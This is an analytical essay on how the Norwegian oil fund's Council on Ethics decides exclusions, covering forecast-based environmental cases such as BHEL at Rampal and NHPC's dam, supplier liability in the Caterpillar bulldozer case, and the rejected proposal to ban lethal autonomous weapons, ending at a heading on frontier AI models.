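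Tjøtta accepts that replacing judgement with strict rules has its own drawbacks. When Norges Bank excluded about 50 companies under the coal rule, its written reasons averaged 17 words per company, and he compares the process to asking an AI system for a list. He would rather have the bank propose each exclusion and a new jury of twelve randomly chosen Norwegians vote on it in secret. Ten jurors would have to agree, and they would give no reasons.

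This might make the decisions seem more legitimate to the public, but it would make them much less consistent. Suppose 80 percent of Norwegians would vote to exclude a certain company. If the jurors voted independently, at least ten of the twelve would vote to exclude it about 56 percent of the time. Two identical companies would then receive different verdicts almost half the time. Discussion among the jurors might change these figures, but a company could still not consult earlier reasoning to learn what it had to change.

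The Council's defence against the charge of vagueness depends heavily on publication, so it has been weaker under the interim guidelines. Outsiders can still study the older recommendations but cannot check whether the Council's unpublished assessments follow them.

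## Cases decided before the harm occurred

The Council on Ethics predicted how Wal-Mart would behave from what the company was already doing, as it does in most conduct cases. In a few environmental cases, however, it advised exclusion before most of the damage had occurred. Its grounds in those cases are relevant to frontier AI, because the fund would also have to assess disasters that critics fear but that have not happened.

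### The Rampal coal plant

Bharat Heavy Electricals Limited (BHEL), a partly state-owned Indian company, makes power plants and other heavy electrical equipment. It won the contract to build a 1,320-megawatt coal-fired power plant at Rampal in southern Bangladesh. The plant's owner was a joint venture between the Indian power company NTPC and the Bangladesh Power Development Board. At the end of 2015, the Norwegian fund held 0.2 percent of BHEL, worth 113 million kroner.

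The site is near the Sundarbans, the largest mangrove forest in the world. The forest shelters Bengal tigers and two threatened species of river dolphin, and it slows the storm surges that flood Bangladesh's coast. About 200,000 people regularly gather food and other resources there. The project's owner said the plant was 14 kilometres from the forest. Other sources said it was 5 to 9 kilometres from the forest's edge at the time the government first protected the area. Bangladeshi law requires a distance of at least 10 kilometres.

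In December 2016, the Council on Ethics' *Tilrådning om å utelukke Bharat Heavy Electricals Limited fra Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2016) advised Norges Bank to exclude the company. Work on the site had begun, but the Council based its case on the damage it expected during the rest of construction. It started from seven questions that it had used in earlier environmental cases:

- Is the damage great?
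- Is it irreversible or long-lasting?
- Does it have serious consequences for people's lives and health?
- Does it result from breaches of national law or international norms?
- Has the company failed to act to prevent it?
- Has the company done enough to repair it?
- Is the company likely to continue the practice?

Some of these questions apply only to damage that has already happened. A company can't repair a riverbed that hasn't been dredged yet, and one that has barely started a project has no practice to continue. But the guidelines required the Council to give considerable weight to future risk, so in effect it asked what the builders planned to do and what the consequences would be.

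Dredging was the more predictable danger. The plans called for removing 30 million cubic metres of mud a few kilometres upstream of a World Heritage site, to make an anchorage where large ships would transfer their cargo to smaller ones. Another 2.1 million cubic metres would come from a stretch of about 16 kilometres further upriver. Dredging stirs up light sediment, which the current spreads. Mangroves grow in mud with almost no oxygen, so they take in air through special roots and pores in their bark, which extra silt can smother. Dredging also changes the depth, the currents and the riverbed, where the dolphins' prey lives. Because the river carries so much silt, crews would have to repeat the work regularly.

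An accident on the river was possible but not certain. The channel is narrow, with shifting sandbanks and tides, in a region exposed to cyclones, and the ships carrying equipment to the plant would be much larger than the usual traffic. The Council did not estimate the probability of an accident, but it thought that a single one could do great damage if nobody dealt with it quickly and correctly.

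### Evidence and safeguards

Most of the Council's figures came from the project's own environmental assessment and a transport study, both prepared by a Bangladeshi public institute, so BHEL could hardly dismiss them as campaigners' estimates. The Council relied heavily on UNESCO, the United Nations agency that oversees World Heritage sites, for the view that the harm would be serious. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee had warned in 2014 that more shipping and dredging would probably do significant harm, and in 2016 a UNESCO mission recommended cancelling the plant and moving it elsewhere. The 2014 review accepted that the plant, 65 kilometres from the World Heritage site, might be able to control its local air and water pollution, which makes the review's warning about shipping and dredging more credible.

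The Council also measured BHEL against a standard of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. Before a client of the corporation starts work in a critical habitat, it must show that no viable alternative exists on less sensitive land, that the project will not measurably harm what makes the habitat valuable, that it will not cause endangered species to decline, and that long-term monitoring is in place. The standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, so although the Council could not prove that the project would reduce the number of dolphins, someone on the project's side had to show that it would not.

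The assessment listed sensible precautions but did not examine whether they would be enough or what would happen if people ignored them. Its table of contents listed a monitoring plan and a cost-benefit analysis, but the document contained neither. It also did not mention shipwrecks. The Council noted that sinking ships will sometimes cause pollution in difficult waters and bad weather, even though the law forbids it.

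The Council on Ethics also concluded that even extensive new safeguards would probably not reduce the risk at this site to an acceptable level. Oil from a damaged ship would reach the shore before a response team could do much about it, and the depots, boats and exercises needed for a better response system would themselves disturb the forest. BHEL's poor preparation strengthened the case against it, but the main problem was the location, which better management could not have changed.

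### The companies' answers

BHEL did not answer the Council's first letter, in May 2016, but it commented on a draft recommendation that October. It wrote that reputable transport firms would carry the goods under the port authorities' supervision, that careful transport was unlikely to harm sensitive areas, and that construction would require no dredging beyond what was already being done. The Council replied that the project description, which covered both construction and operation, clearly provided for large-scale dredging.

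BHEL may have had a better point about dredging than the Council allowed. The planners wanted the new anchorage for coal ships, which would come once the plant was running. The Council assumed that construction would need about as much dredging as operation, and thought construction cargo would probably use the same anchorage. If BHEL was right, much of the dredging would have come later and served the plant's owners. But a builder still contributes to that dredging in the ordinary sense, because nobody would need to bring coal up the river without the plant. The Council did not need this argument, since it thought BHEL's own shipping was risky enough. It held BHEL partly responsible for that shipping even if other firms supplied the vessels.

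Two years earlier, the Council on Ethics' *Tilrådning om utelukkelse av NTPC Limited fra investeringsuniverset til Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2014) had recommended excluding NTPC over the same plant. It also covered the nearly one million tonnes of ash the plant would produce each year, which could release arsenic and mercury into drinking water. NTPC's defence was different then. It answered that Bangladesh was a poor country with a great need for electricity, and that the World Heritage site was far enough away.

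NTPC's argument from poverty is serious, but the Council's seven questions leave little room for it. They cover how bad the damage is and what the company has done about it, but not what good the project would do. The Council pointed out that some of the electricity would go to India, which weakens the argument without answering it. A better answer is that the company could have supplied the same electricity from another site. If a project's benefits could not be separated from its dangers, that answer would be unavailable, and the criterion gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

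### Three accidents and an exclusion

The Council sent its advice on NTPC on 3 December 2014. That month an oil tanker, the *Southern Star VII*, collided with another vessel in a dolphin sanctuary near Rampal and spilled 350,000 litres of heavy fuel oil. After eight days the oil had affected at least 350 square kilometres. The authorities lacked the equipment to keep it from reaching land. Local people did much of the cleaning without effective protection and were paid per litre collected. In May 2015 a ship carrying 300 tonnes of fertiliser sank in the Sundarbans, and nobody removed the ship or its cargo. In October another ship sank with 1,200 tonnes of coal.

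The Council on Ethics cited all three accidents in its case against BHEL as a sign that the risk was real. The accidents confirmed two parts of the 2014 forecast, that ships have serious accidents on these rivers and that nobody there could contain the results. Even if accidents happened independently at an average rate of only one a year, the chance of at least one in two years would be about 86 percent. But this is the risk from all shipping in the area. The accidents did not show how much the plant's own ships would add to it, and they did not test the forecast about dredging.

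Norges Bank excluded BHEL in May 2017 because of "the risk of severe environmental damage", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund Drops Bharat Heavy on Environmental Risk* (2017). Its board said it had not independently assessed every aspect of the Council's recommendation but was satisfied that the company met the criteria for exclusion, according to Business Standard's *Norway sovereign wealth fund excludes BHEL from portfolio*. The board therefore relied largely on the Council's forecast. The pension company KLP also excluded BHEL, and its *Beslutning om utelukkelse av Bharat Heavy* cites the Council's recommendation and UNESCO's mission.

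The exclusion did not stop the project, and the plant's first unit entered service in 2022. This is little evidence of whether the Council was right, because its forecast concerned the river and the forest. To check it, somebody would have to compare silt, mangroves and dolphins before and after the work. That is harder because, as the Council had complained, there was too little information about the project's monitoring or the baseline it would use, which had also made the risk harder to accept.

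### A dam that would flood a forest

The harm depended less on chance in the case of another Indian company, NHPC, which was planning a dam that would flood more than 30 square kilometres, mostly forest, in an area exceptionally rich in species. The Council on Ethics recommended excluding the company in February 2022, and Norges Bank announced the exclusion that September.

A dam of this kind works by flooding the land behind it, so better management could not prevent the flooding. The Council expected the flooding to harm threatened species that live nowhere else. It also objected to NHPC's plan to run the power station by releasing water in bursts when demand for electricity was high. The resulting changes in the river's flow would harm the endangered Ganges river dolphin and put people along the banks in danger. NHPC did not reply to the Council's questions.

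Scientists had recently found new species in forests west of the project, so nobody could list everything the reservoir might destroy. This uncertainty did little to weaken the forecast, because flooding would destroy the forest regardless of which species lived there. In its rainforest cases, the Council also treats scientific doubt as a reason for caution.

The NHPC forecast rested almost entirely on known physical effects. The Rampal forecast relied on physical effects too, but also on legal and professional norms, such as the World Bank standard. The Council did not need to show in either case that the company had caused similar damage elsewhere. In a corruption case, by contrast, the Council has to judge whether managers will enforce their own rules. When Norges Bank excluded BHEL, it also announced that it would follow up corruption risks with the Italian companies Eni and Saipem rather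 than exclude them. The bank may have made the milder choice because it is harder to predict whether a manager will pay a bribe than how dredging will affect a riverbed, though it may also have had other reasons.

### The greenhouse-gas criterion

The Council did not count the Rampal plant's carbon dioxide among the main risks in either recommendation. Carbon dioxide from one chimney mixes with emissions from everywhere else, so nobody can trace a particular flood or drought to a particular company. Since 2016 the fund has had a conduct criterion for this kind of harm.

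The criterion covers acts or omissions that, at the level of the whole company, lead to greenhouse gas emissions to an unacceptable degree (Norwegian wording quoted in a submission by Norway's national human rights institution, NIM 2025). The fund must therefore add up a company's emissions and cannot exclude it merely because one factory emits heavily. Climate scientists have established that more greenhouse gas means more warming, so the fund can use emissions that companies can measure today, without predicting the harm they will cause across the world over many decades.

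This still leaves open how much is unacceptable. Every large manufacturer emits greenhouse gases, and a fund that did not want to exclude whole industries would naturally compare each company with others that make the same product. Even then, the result depends on what the comparison counts, as an example of two hypothetical oil producers shows.

| | Producer X | Producer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels produced each day | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
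| Emissions from producing one barrel | 20 kg | 80 kg |
| Total emissions from production each day | 20,000 tonnes | 16,000 tonnes |
| Emissions per barrel if burning it adds 400 kg | 420 kg | 480 kg |

X emits more in total, but Y emits four times as much per barrel. If the fund also counted emissions from customers burning the oil, Y would emit only about 14 percent more per barrel. The phrase "whole company" does not make clear which of these figures matters. As with Walmart, a comparison within the industry also does not show whether the industry itself is acceptable.

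The fund has rarely used the criterion. According to NIM, the Council made five recommendations under it, and Norges Bank excluded four companies. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that all four are Canadian. They extract oil from oil sands, which takes much more energy than pumping ordinary crude, and they resemble producer Y. Some much larger oil companies stayed in the fund, which suggests that emissions per barrel counted for more than total emissions.

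The coal rule has led to about sixteen times as many exclusions as the greenhouse gas emissions criterion. The coal rule's limit for very large operations is 20 million tonnes of coal mined a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. The two criteria concern much the same harm, but only the coal rule sets numerical limits, while the emissions criterion uses the word "unacceptable". The difference in exclusions may have other causes, since many companies burn coal and Norges Bank could always apply the coal rule without the Council. Still, however confident the bank is in climate science, it has to judge what level of emissions is unacceptable for a particular company.

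Since 2022, Norges Bank has been able to exclude companies over their emissions without advice from the Council on Ethics, and the Council has not dealt with the criterion since then. Norges Bank's *Undersøkelse av håndtering av klimarisiko i Statens pensjonsfond utland* explains that the interim guidelines of November 2025 connected both climate-related rules to active ownership. The Gjedrem committee would keep the current wording of both rules and, according to Tveitdal, proposes no tightening.

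The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because it thinks extensive exclusions could limit the fund's choices and reduce its returns. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance says this would weaken the climate rules in practice. That seems likely for the greenhouse-gas criterion in particular, because it has no precise threshold that would make it obvious when the bank had set the rule aside for money. The bank could simply find that a company's emissions were acceptable.

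### What made the forecasts usable

In all these cases the Council or the bank knew how the harm would come about. Silt smothers roots, reservoirs flood forests and greenhouse gases trap heat. The details could be very uncertain, but nobody seriously doubted that, for example, 30 million cubic metres of dredging would harm the mangroves.

At Rampal and at NHPC's dam, the expected harm was also limited to a stretch of river and an area of forest, with identifiable species and people, so an outsider could examine what was at risk. Climate damage has no such boundary, but the fund could compare companies by their tonnes of emissions. People also had long experience of similar activities. Ships had sunk in narrow channels and dams had flooded valleys, so the Council could estimate the effects of another project before they occurred.

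The companies' plans also helped the Council. BHEL had a contract and a detailed project description, and NHPC had a dam design. Because the companies had announced what they intended to build, the Council mostly had to predict the environmental effects, which is easier than predicting how a company will behave under pressure.

These environmental exclusions show that the Council will act before damage occurs when it thinks the damage likely. The Council called the risk at Rampal high, and the reservoir was certain to flood the forest if NHPC built the dam. Neither case resembles the company in the earlier comparison, which had a 1 percent chance of harming 100,000 people, and they give little guidance on a danger that is improbable, enormous and unprecedented. The nuclear exclusions do not help either, since they required no estimate of risk.

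It is also hard to tell how weak a forecast would have to be for the Council on Ethics to reject it. In its review of 2015 to 2025, the Council describes no company that it declined to act against because the future was too uncertain. Total comes closest, but the Council also had reasons to think that the company had improved. If the Council has dropped other cases because it could not predict what would happen, it has probably not published its reasons.

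## When a company answers for what its customers do

BHEL was helping to build the power plant at Rampal, so the Council on Ethics could judge the company mostly by its own plans. Other companies sell something to an army or a police force, which then uses it to destroy homes or track down dissidents. These sellers can also fall under the conduct criteria, which apply to any company that "contributes to or is responsible for" a serious violation.

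### Doing harm, supplying it and profiting from it

A company is responsible for what it does through its own staff and operations, as Wal-Mart was for the treatment of workers in its American shops. It contributes to a wrong when it helps someone else commit it. According to the Council on Ethics, the Graver committee required that the wrong be foreseeable and have a systematic connection or causal link to the company's operations. The Mestad committee later recommended a slightly broader reading that also covered violations in a company's supply chain.

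The Council has applied this idea broadly to the Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, which it regards as a violation of international law. It has recommended excluding companies that build the settlements and companies that supply their critical infrastructure. In 2025 it also recommended excluding five Israeli banks because their financing contributes to the construction. The fund has excluded fourteen companies because of their business links to the settlements.

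A company can profit from a wrong without contributing to it. A hotel that fills up with foreign contractors during a war earns more because of the war, but it does not help anyone to fight. Its position is much like that of the bank robber's children in the Graver committee's example. Suppliers usually profit as well, but the fund can exclude them because of what they supply.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard on the subject, include a category between contributing to a harm and having nothing to do with it. A company can be "directly linked" to a harm through its products or business partners without having contributed to it, and it should then use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm. LO commissioned *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026) to examine how the fund could invest in line with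 international standards of this kind. The fund's guidelines have no "directly linked" category, so the Council has to decide whether a seller has contributed or not. The Gjedrem committee would not add one. According to NHH's summary, its proposed guidelines still refer to companies that "contribute to, or are themselves responsible for" serious breaches.

### What makes a supplier a contributor

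The Council has no separate checklist for suppliers, but its reasoning keeps returning to four considerations:

- how specific the product, or the particular delivery, is to the harm
- what the company knew about the customer and the likely use
- whether the company could refuse, restrict or influence the sale
- whether the supply continues

The last of these follows from the rule against punishing companies for their past. Campaign groups and the UN publish lists of companies with ties to the West Bank, and many of the lists include companies that have ended those ties. The Council uses the lists as leads, but it recommends exclusion only if a company's connection to the violation is close and ongoing. Similarly, several companies in the fund do business in Russia, and the Council does not consider that sufficient grounds for exclusion. But the fund has excluded two companies since February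 2022 for their links to Russia's warfare.

These considerations do not include whether the violations served the company's interests, which was part of the 2005 test for Total and Wal-Mart. A company that sells a machine to an army gets the same price whether or not the army uses it lawfully, so this part of the test fits suppliers badly, and the Council did not apply it to Caterpillar.

### Arms for states that break the laws of war

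In 2021, politicians added a criterion for companies that sell weapons to states at war, if those states use the weapons to commit "serious and systematic violations" of the international rules on how wars may be fought. Another rule covers sales of weapons or military equipment to states whose government bonds the fund may not buy. Under this rule, the Council doesn't have to study how the buyer fights, because the authorities have already decided that the fund should not lend to that state.

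The new criterion had an effect almost at once. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2022*, it led to several recommendations that year over weapons sold to Myanmar, where Total had its pipeline and the army had seized power again in 2021. The Council also opened ten cases about companies in financial partnerships with Myanmar's armed forces. Such partners sell the army no weapons but may help pay for them by sharing revenue. In 2005 the Council had decided that Total's tax payments to the military government were not enough for exclusion. A partnership with the army itself is a closer connection because the money goes to the people who commit the violations.

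The Council on Ethics investigated arms suppliers over the war in Gaza in 2024 and 2025 but recommended excluding none of them under the same criterion. This was partly because the fund had already excluded several companies that supplied relevant weapons to Israel, so the Council did not assess them. The criterion also has two limits that are easy to miss in its wording. It covers only weapons of a type that can target civilians in particular, which presumably leaves out air-defence missiles, and the deliveries must be ongoing or recent. Most of the suppliers that the Council examined fell outside at least one of these limits.

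The Gjedrem committee apparently wants to abolish the criterion. Realtid reports that the committee would remove the requirement to assess whether buyers use weapons in line with international humanitarian law, and that it wants the fund to be able to invest in companies whose weapons Norway needs for its own defence. UA.News, relaying Al Jazeera, reports that the committee also wants the change because it thinks Norway should respond to other states' conduct through ordinary diplomacy rather than through the fund's investments.

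The argument about diplomacy has some merit. To exclude an arms company under this criterion, a body appointed by the Norwegian state must conclude that a foreign government systematically violates the laws of war. That government, and the one that licensed the export, may well take this as an official accusation. Also, unlike in most businesses, governments decide who may buy arms, so if Norway thinks an ally should stop arming someone, it can tell the ally.

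But the fund would still have to make such judgements if the criterion were deleted. Another conduct criterion covers companies that contribute to "serious violations of the rights of individuals" during wars and other conflicts. The Council used this broader rule against Caterpillar, and in that case too it had to conclude that Israel was breaking the law. If the broader rule stays, the Council could in principle also use it against a company that sells bombs. The company's lawyers would reasonably answer that politicians had just abolished the rule for arms sales and must have intended to stop such exclusions. If that argument succeeded, the fund might exclude a company for supplying an army's bulldozers while keeping one that supplied its bombs.

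The criterion has also done less diplomatic damage than the committee's argument might suggest. The exclusion that angered Washington was Caterpillar's, which came under the broader rule. The Norwegian humanitarian organisation Norsk Folkehjelp warns in *Det finnes grenser i krig* that the committee's proposals could make it easier for the fund to own companies that contribute to grave abuses, and demands that the fund exclude companies that contribute to war crimes. The warning seems right about arms sales, at least to buyers such as Myanmar's army, unless the companion rule on government bonds happens to cover those buyers.

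### Caterpillar's bulldozers

At the end of 2024 the fund owned 1.23 percent of Caterpillar, a stake worth 24.4 billion kroner. The company makes heavy construction machinery, including bulldozers that builders, miners and farmers use all over the world. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) concerns one large bulldozer, the D9. Caterpillar makes it as a civilian machine and sells it to the US government, which passes it on to Israel through its Foreign Military Sales programme. Other firms then add armour and weapons, and sometimes remote control.

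The Council easily showed that the Israeli military used these machines to destroy Palestinian property. The UN's humanitarian office had counted 12,936 demolished properties in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009, including more than 4,500 homes. In about 80 percent of cases the authorities mainly cited a missing building permit, and about 10 percent of the demolitions were punishments. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that both practices were unlawful. It noted that Israel rejected 90 percent of Palestinians' permit applications and approved 60 to 70 percent of settlers'. The Council could therefore rely on the court's opinion that the demolitions were illegal, whereas in a conflict it often has to judge legality itself. It had no such opinion on the destruction in Gaza, where it relied on what it called numerous credible sources and acknowledged that other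 weapons had caused a large part of the damage.

Most of the argument was about Caterpillar's role. The company told the Council in November 2024 that it had never sold the bulldozers directly to the Israeli military and that other parties had adapted them for war. It found it difficult to track how customers used its equipment after delivery. For sales through the American programme, it relied on the US government's assessments and cited possible restrictions on deliveries as a sign that these assessments had an effect.

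Caterpillar also confirmed that it knew where the machines went. Israel was the only country that received D9s through the programme, apart from perhaps a couple of vehicles for Egypt. That admission greatly weakened the company's defence about keeping track of equipment. A company that sells to thousands of dealers can't follow every machine, but Caterpillar knew the final customer for these before it built them.

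The resumption of deliveries decided the case. The Council had looked at Caterpillar in 2024 and dropped the matter because the United States had suspended deliveries out of concern about the humanitarian consequences of Israel's campaign. In the spring of 2025 the American authorities allowed deliveries to resume, and in May Caterpillar confirmed that it had a new order, with deliveries to begin within months. The Council sent the company a draft in June, received no comments, and recommended exclusion on 2 July. The demolitions had continued in between, and the company had known about them throughout, but now it was about to supply more machines.

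KLP, another Norwegian investor, excluded Caterpillar in June 2024 over violations in the West Bank that the company's products "may have" enabled (KLP, 2024). KLP and the oil fund both used the phrase "unacceptable risk" but reached different decisions that year. KLP seems to have given less weight than the Council to whether deliveries were continuing.

Wergeland and Lydersen note that the American reaction to the fund's exit was immediate. Norway suspended new exclusions that November. In its instructions to the Gjedrem committee, the government dwelt on rivalry between great powers and warned that it would be harder for the fund to remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. Caterpillar is not one of those, so ministers were evidently thinking about which companies might be excluded next.

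### Should the American government's approval have settled the matter?

Caterpillar sold a lawful civilian machine to its own elected government, which had a procedure for deciding whether a foreign army should have it. That procedure was a real check, since it had stopped deliveries in 2024. If every manufacturer made its own judgement about its government's allies, sales departments would be setting foreign policy. A critic can add that the US government, which chooses to hand over the machines, is closer to the demolitions than Caterpillar is, yet the fund lends to that government by buying its bonds.

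The point about bonds shows a gap between how the fund treats companies and how it treats states, but it does little to help Caterpillar. The ethical guidelines for companies do not cover governments, and a gap in one rule is a poor reason to abandon another. The Council could reply to the point about government approval that it has never treated legality as sufficient, since the fund excluded American makers of cluster munitions that had broken no American law. A company that relies entirely on approval also lets its government decide whether the demolitions matter, and the history of the deliveries counts against doing so. Washington stopped the bulldozers and then released them under a new president, and the Council describes no improvement in how the Israeli military used them.

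The Council's case is weaker on control. It does not discuss whether Caterpillar could realistically have refused an order from the American government, or the consequences of refusing, and says only that the company took no discernible steps to prevent the misuse. That is a fair criticism, because Caterpillar could at least have raised the matter with the officials who placed the order, and it gave the Council no sign that it had. The Council would have faced a harder decision if Caterpillar had objected without success and then delivered anyway, knowing what would happen.

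In cases concerning Gaza and the West Bank, the Council recommended excluding a maker of construction machinery under the broader criterion, but no seller of weapons under the criterion written for weapons. It seems more likely that politicians drew the arms rule too narrowly than that the Council stretched the broader one, since a rule that covers only recent deliveries of certain weapons was bound to miss most of what an army uses.

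However, the Council began to take a stricter line even though politicians had not changed the wording. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to divest from companies aiding Israel* (2024) describes a letter of 30 August 2024 in which the Council set out a tougher interpretation of the standard for companies that aid Israel's operations in occupied territory. The Council had waited for politicians to extend the rule to nuclear submarines, but it has more room to interpret "contributes to", which was always a matter of judgement. The International Court had also issued its opinion six weeks before the letter. Still, a company that had read the guidelines and the older cases could fairly have complained that the standard had changed.

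### Surveillance technology

Surveillance products are the hardest kind of supply for an outsider to assess, even though they may be much more closely tied to the abuse than a bulldozer is. When a bulldozer demolishes a house, the owners see it happen and someone often films it. A government that reads people's messages leaves much less evidence, and the victims may never find out how the police knew where to find them.

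By 2022 the Council on Ethics had begun to look at the surveillance industry systematically. Its chair at the time, Johan Andresen, wrote that mass surveillance carried a "permanent and growing risk" of contributing to serious violations, because states could use it to detain political opponents and to torture and kill. He also noted that regulation was slow and mostly regional, and thought the Council could help develop norms for companies in the meantime. The sale of mass surveillance technology was among the more common topics in the 81 cases the Council opened that year.

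In 2023 Norges Bank put two partners of a state-owned telephone company in Myanmar under observation. The government could use the company's network to watch the people who made calls on it, and the bank acted because of the risk that the two partners were contributing to the abuses this made possible. Neither partner sold spying equipment, but both helped to keep running a general service that a state misused, which made their position closer to the settlement banks' than to Caterpillar's.

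Placing the companies under observation let the Council on Ethics talk with them for several years. By the end of 2025, the companies had changed the partnership agreement to separate their organisation and finances from the state company's. They had also set up regular checks on human rights risks after talks with non-governmental organisations. The Council took this as a sign that they were working more systematically to reduce the risk. The separation should reduce the companies' involvement in what the state company does, which counts as progress under the fund's rule because the rule concerns a company's contribution. But it would not by itself stop the government from listening to calls, so people in Myanmar may be no safer.

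Secrecy about customers is a further difficulty. The US government had published a notice of the bulldozer sale, and Caterpillar confirmed the order when the Council asked. A seller of interception software will often refuse to name its customers and may have promised them not to. The Council can't make the company answer, but it can count the company's silence against it. A company that sells intrusive tools to governments it won't identify therefore can't expect the Council to assume that they are all democracies, though the Council would still need some evidence about that company.

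### One use among thousands

Bulldozers and telephone networks have many uses, most of them harmless. In its report for 2024, the Council on Ethics explained why it rarely holds makers of construction machinery responsible for what builders do with it. Owners use the machines for all sorts of work and resell them, often over many years, so it is very hard to trace a particular misuse back to the manufacturer. In July 2025 the Council said Caterpillar's case was of a "fundamentally different nature", though the product was the same kind of machine.

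The difference is which sales one counts. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 bulldozers a year, and one army buys 100 of them and uses 60 for unlawful demolitions.

| Sales counted | Bulldozers sold | Used for unlawful demolitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all customers | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| The same model, all customers | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| The army's order | 100 | 60 | 60% |

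The manufacturer is likely to describe its product by the first row, and a campaigner by the last. The Council in effect used the last row for Caterpillar, although it gave no percentage and accepted that some of the military's uses might be lawful. The last row seems right, because the company could refuse the army's order and still sell bulldozers to builders and farmers.

A company that can't tell its customers apart has no such choice. A firm that sells cheap radios through thousands of shops can only sell to everyone or to no one, and withdrawing the radio would deprive all the harmless users too. It is fair to use the first row for such a company, so only a very severe harm or a fairly large share of misuse could make it responsible. Other companies fall in between because they could tell their customers apart if they took the trouble. A fund that cares about prevention should probably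 treat them as if they had done so.

Critics of the Caterpillar decision fear that it could apply to almost any supplier. Armies need fuel, lorries, boots, telephones and software as well as bulldozers, and anyone who sells to an army knows roughly what it does. If knowing the customer is enough to justify exclusion, an investor with shares across the whole world market would have to sell a good part of its holdings whenever a large country commits serious abuses in a war. The Norwegian government worried most about cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage.

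In practice the Council has been much more selective than this. In 2025 it assessed about 45 companies from the Middle East, almost all of them because of the West Bank and Gaza. The same conflict accounted for just under half of the roughly 100 European companies it assessed and was the main topic among about 120 from the Americas. The Council therefore probably looked at well over a hundred companies with possible links to the conflict, and it recommended excluding only the five banks and Caterpillar. This suggests that most suppliers pass, but not conclusively, because the suspension came during a new review and nobody knows how many more recommendations that review would have produced.

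Knowledge, continued supply and the product's role in the harm explain much of this selectivity. A boot maker knows that soldiers will wear its boots, but boots are not central to demolishing a village. Caterpillar knew about a specific, well-documented misuse in which its machines were central, and it was about to deliver more of them. A supplier would have had a much better defence if any one of these factors had been missing.

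The same considerations count both for and against a cloud provider. In its favour, computing power is even more general than a bulldozer, and the provider often can't see what a customer stores or calculates, sometimes because it has promised not to look. But a manufacturer loses control of a bulldozer once it leaves the factory, while a cloud service continues only as long as the provider keeps its machines running, so the provider can't argue that it delivered the product years ago. It can also set terms of use and cut off a customer who breaks them. Once someone has shown it good evidence of a particular abuse, each further month of service is a decision to continue. The reply that protects the boot maker therefore protects a cloud provider much less, at least if the provider serves the military directly and the service matters to the abuse.

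This reasoning could encourage companies to learn as little as possible about their customers, since ignorance would be a defence. The Council reduces this incentive by counting silence against a company, and it expects more caution as a conflict gets worse. Norges Bank could also consider what a company was doing to reduce the risk before excluding it, and a provider that had never asked what a defence ministry wanted its servers for would have a poor answer. Companies still have a reason not to investigate, because one that finds abuse has to give up the customer or accept a much higher risk of exclusion.

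The Council on Ethics had not published a recommendation on a large cloud provider when the rules changed. In December 2025 it sent Norges Bank its first risk assessment under the interim guidelines, about a company with ties to the West Bank settlements. It has not named the company.

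## Could AI development be excluded as a product?

The case against Caterpillar depended on what the company knew about one buyer and on a new order for bulldozers. A rule excluding frontier AI as a product would make such an inquiry unnecessary. The fund's list of forbidden products has never included an AI product, though a government committee once proposed adding one.

### The proposal to list autonomous weapons

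In *Verdier og ansvar* (Mestad, Andresen and colleagues, 2020), the committee that reviewed the guidelines under Ola Mestad unanimously recommended adding lethal autonomous weapons, meaning systems that kill people without direct human control over the decision to use force.

Part of the committee's objection fits the "normal use" test. To obey the laws of war, such a weapon would have to tell soldiers from civilians, recognise when someone is wounded or surrendering, and weigh civilian safety against military need. The committee expected designers to rely on pattern recognition, which is error-prone and open to enemy manipulation. It therefore saw a high risk, at least in the short term, that normal use would violate humanitarian principles.

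But the committee conceded that armies might use some of these weapons only where there were few or no civilians, and that the technology might one day identify military targets more precisely than people do. An objection based on mistakes would then be much weaker. Better technology would not remove the committee's other objection, which was that the laws of war hold people responsible for their decisions, and it is unclear who is responsible when a machine decides to kill. To bring this concern within the weapons rule, the committee read "fundamental humanitarian principles" as including the Martens clause, which appeals to the public conscience and was first adopted in an 1899 treaty. On that reading, a weapon could violate those principles even if it hit only lawful targets.

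The government declined the proposal in April 2021. It agreed that the weapons were fundamentally problematic, but the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021) says it left them off the list because there was no clear definition and, according to the committee, nobody had yet used such weapons. The ministry promised to keep examining the matter.

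A month later the Storting's foreign affairs and defence committee discussed the weapons, as recorded in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utenriks- og forsvarskomiteen om Representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentantene*. The committee's members, from seven parties, all doubted that anyone could develop fully autonomous weapons that complied with international law. The Conservatives, Liberals and Christian Democrats expected the fund to get its new criterion once there was a precise enough definition. The Socialist Left member was very disappointed that it had not come already. He added that the government's strategy for the defence industry named autonomous systems and AI as one of eight priority fields.

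The lack of a definition does not seem decisive, since the Council had no agreed definition of cluster munitions until the 2008 treaty, as Mestad and colleagues noted. But anyone could recognize a cluster shell by the bomblets inside it, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, often in software, and it comes in degrees. The firm that screened arms companies for the Council told the committee that it did not yet offer a search for makers of autonomous weapons.

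The ministry's other reason has become weaker. Armies in Ukraine have used drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators. If the operator chose the target beforehand, the drone may not clearly count as autonomous in the committee's sense, so the spread of these weapons has made the lack of a definition a bigger problem.

International talks might produce a definition of autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN convention on inhumane weapons. In 2020 the Mestad committee thought a binding agreement there was unlikely, but that willing states might negotiate one elsewhere, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Governments later gave an expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, so a single government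 can block agreement.

The Gjedrem committee would leave the other weapons bans as they are. In *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne*, Fouche and Wagner (2026) mention no committee proposal on autonomous weapons and write that observers consider parliamentary approval of the committee's plans certain. A new weapon therefore seems unlikely to be added to the list in 2027.

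### A frontier model as a product

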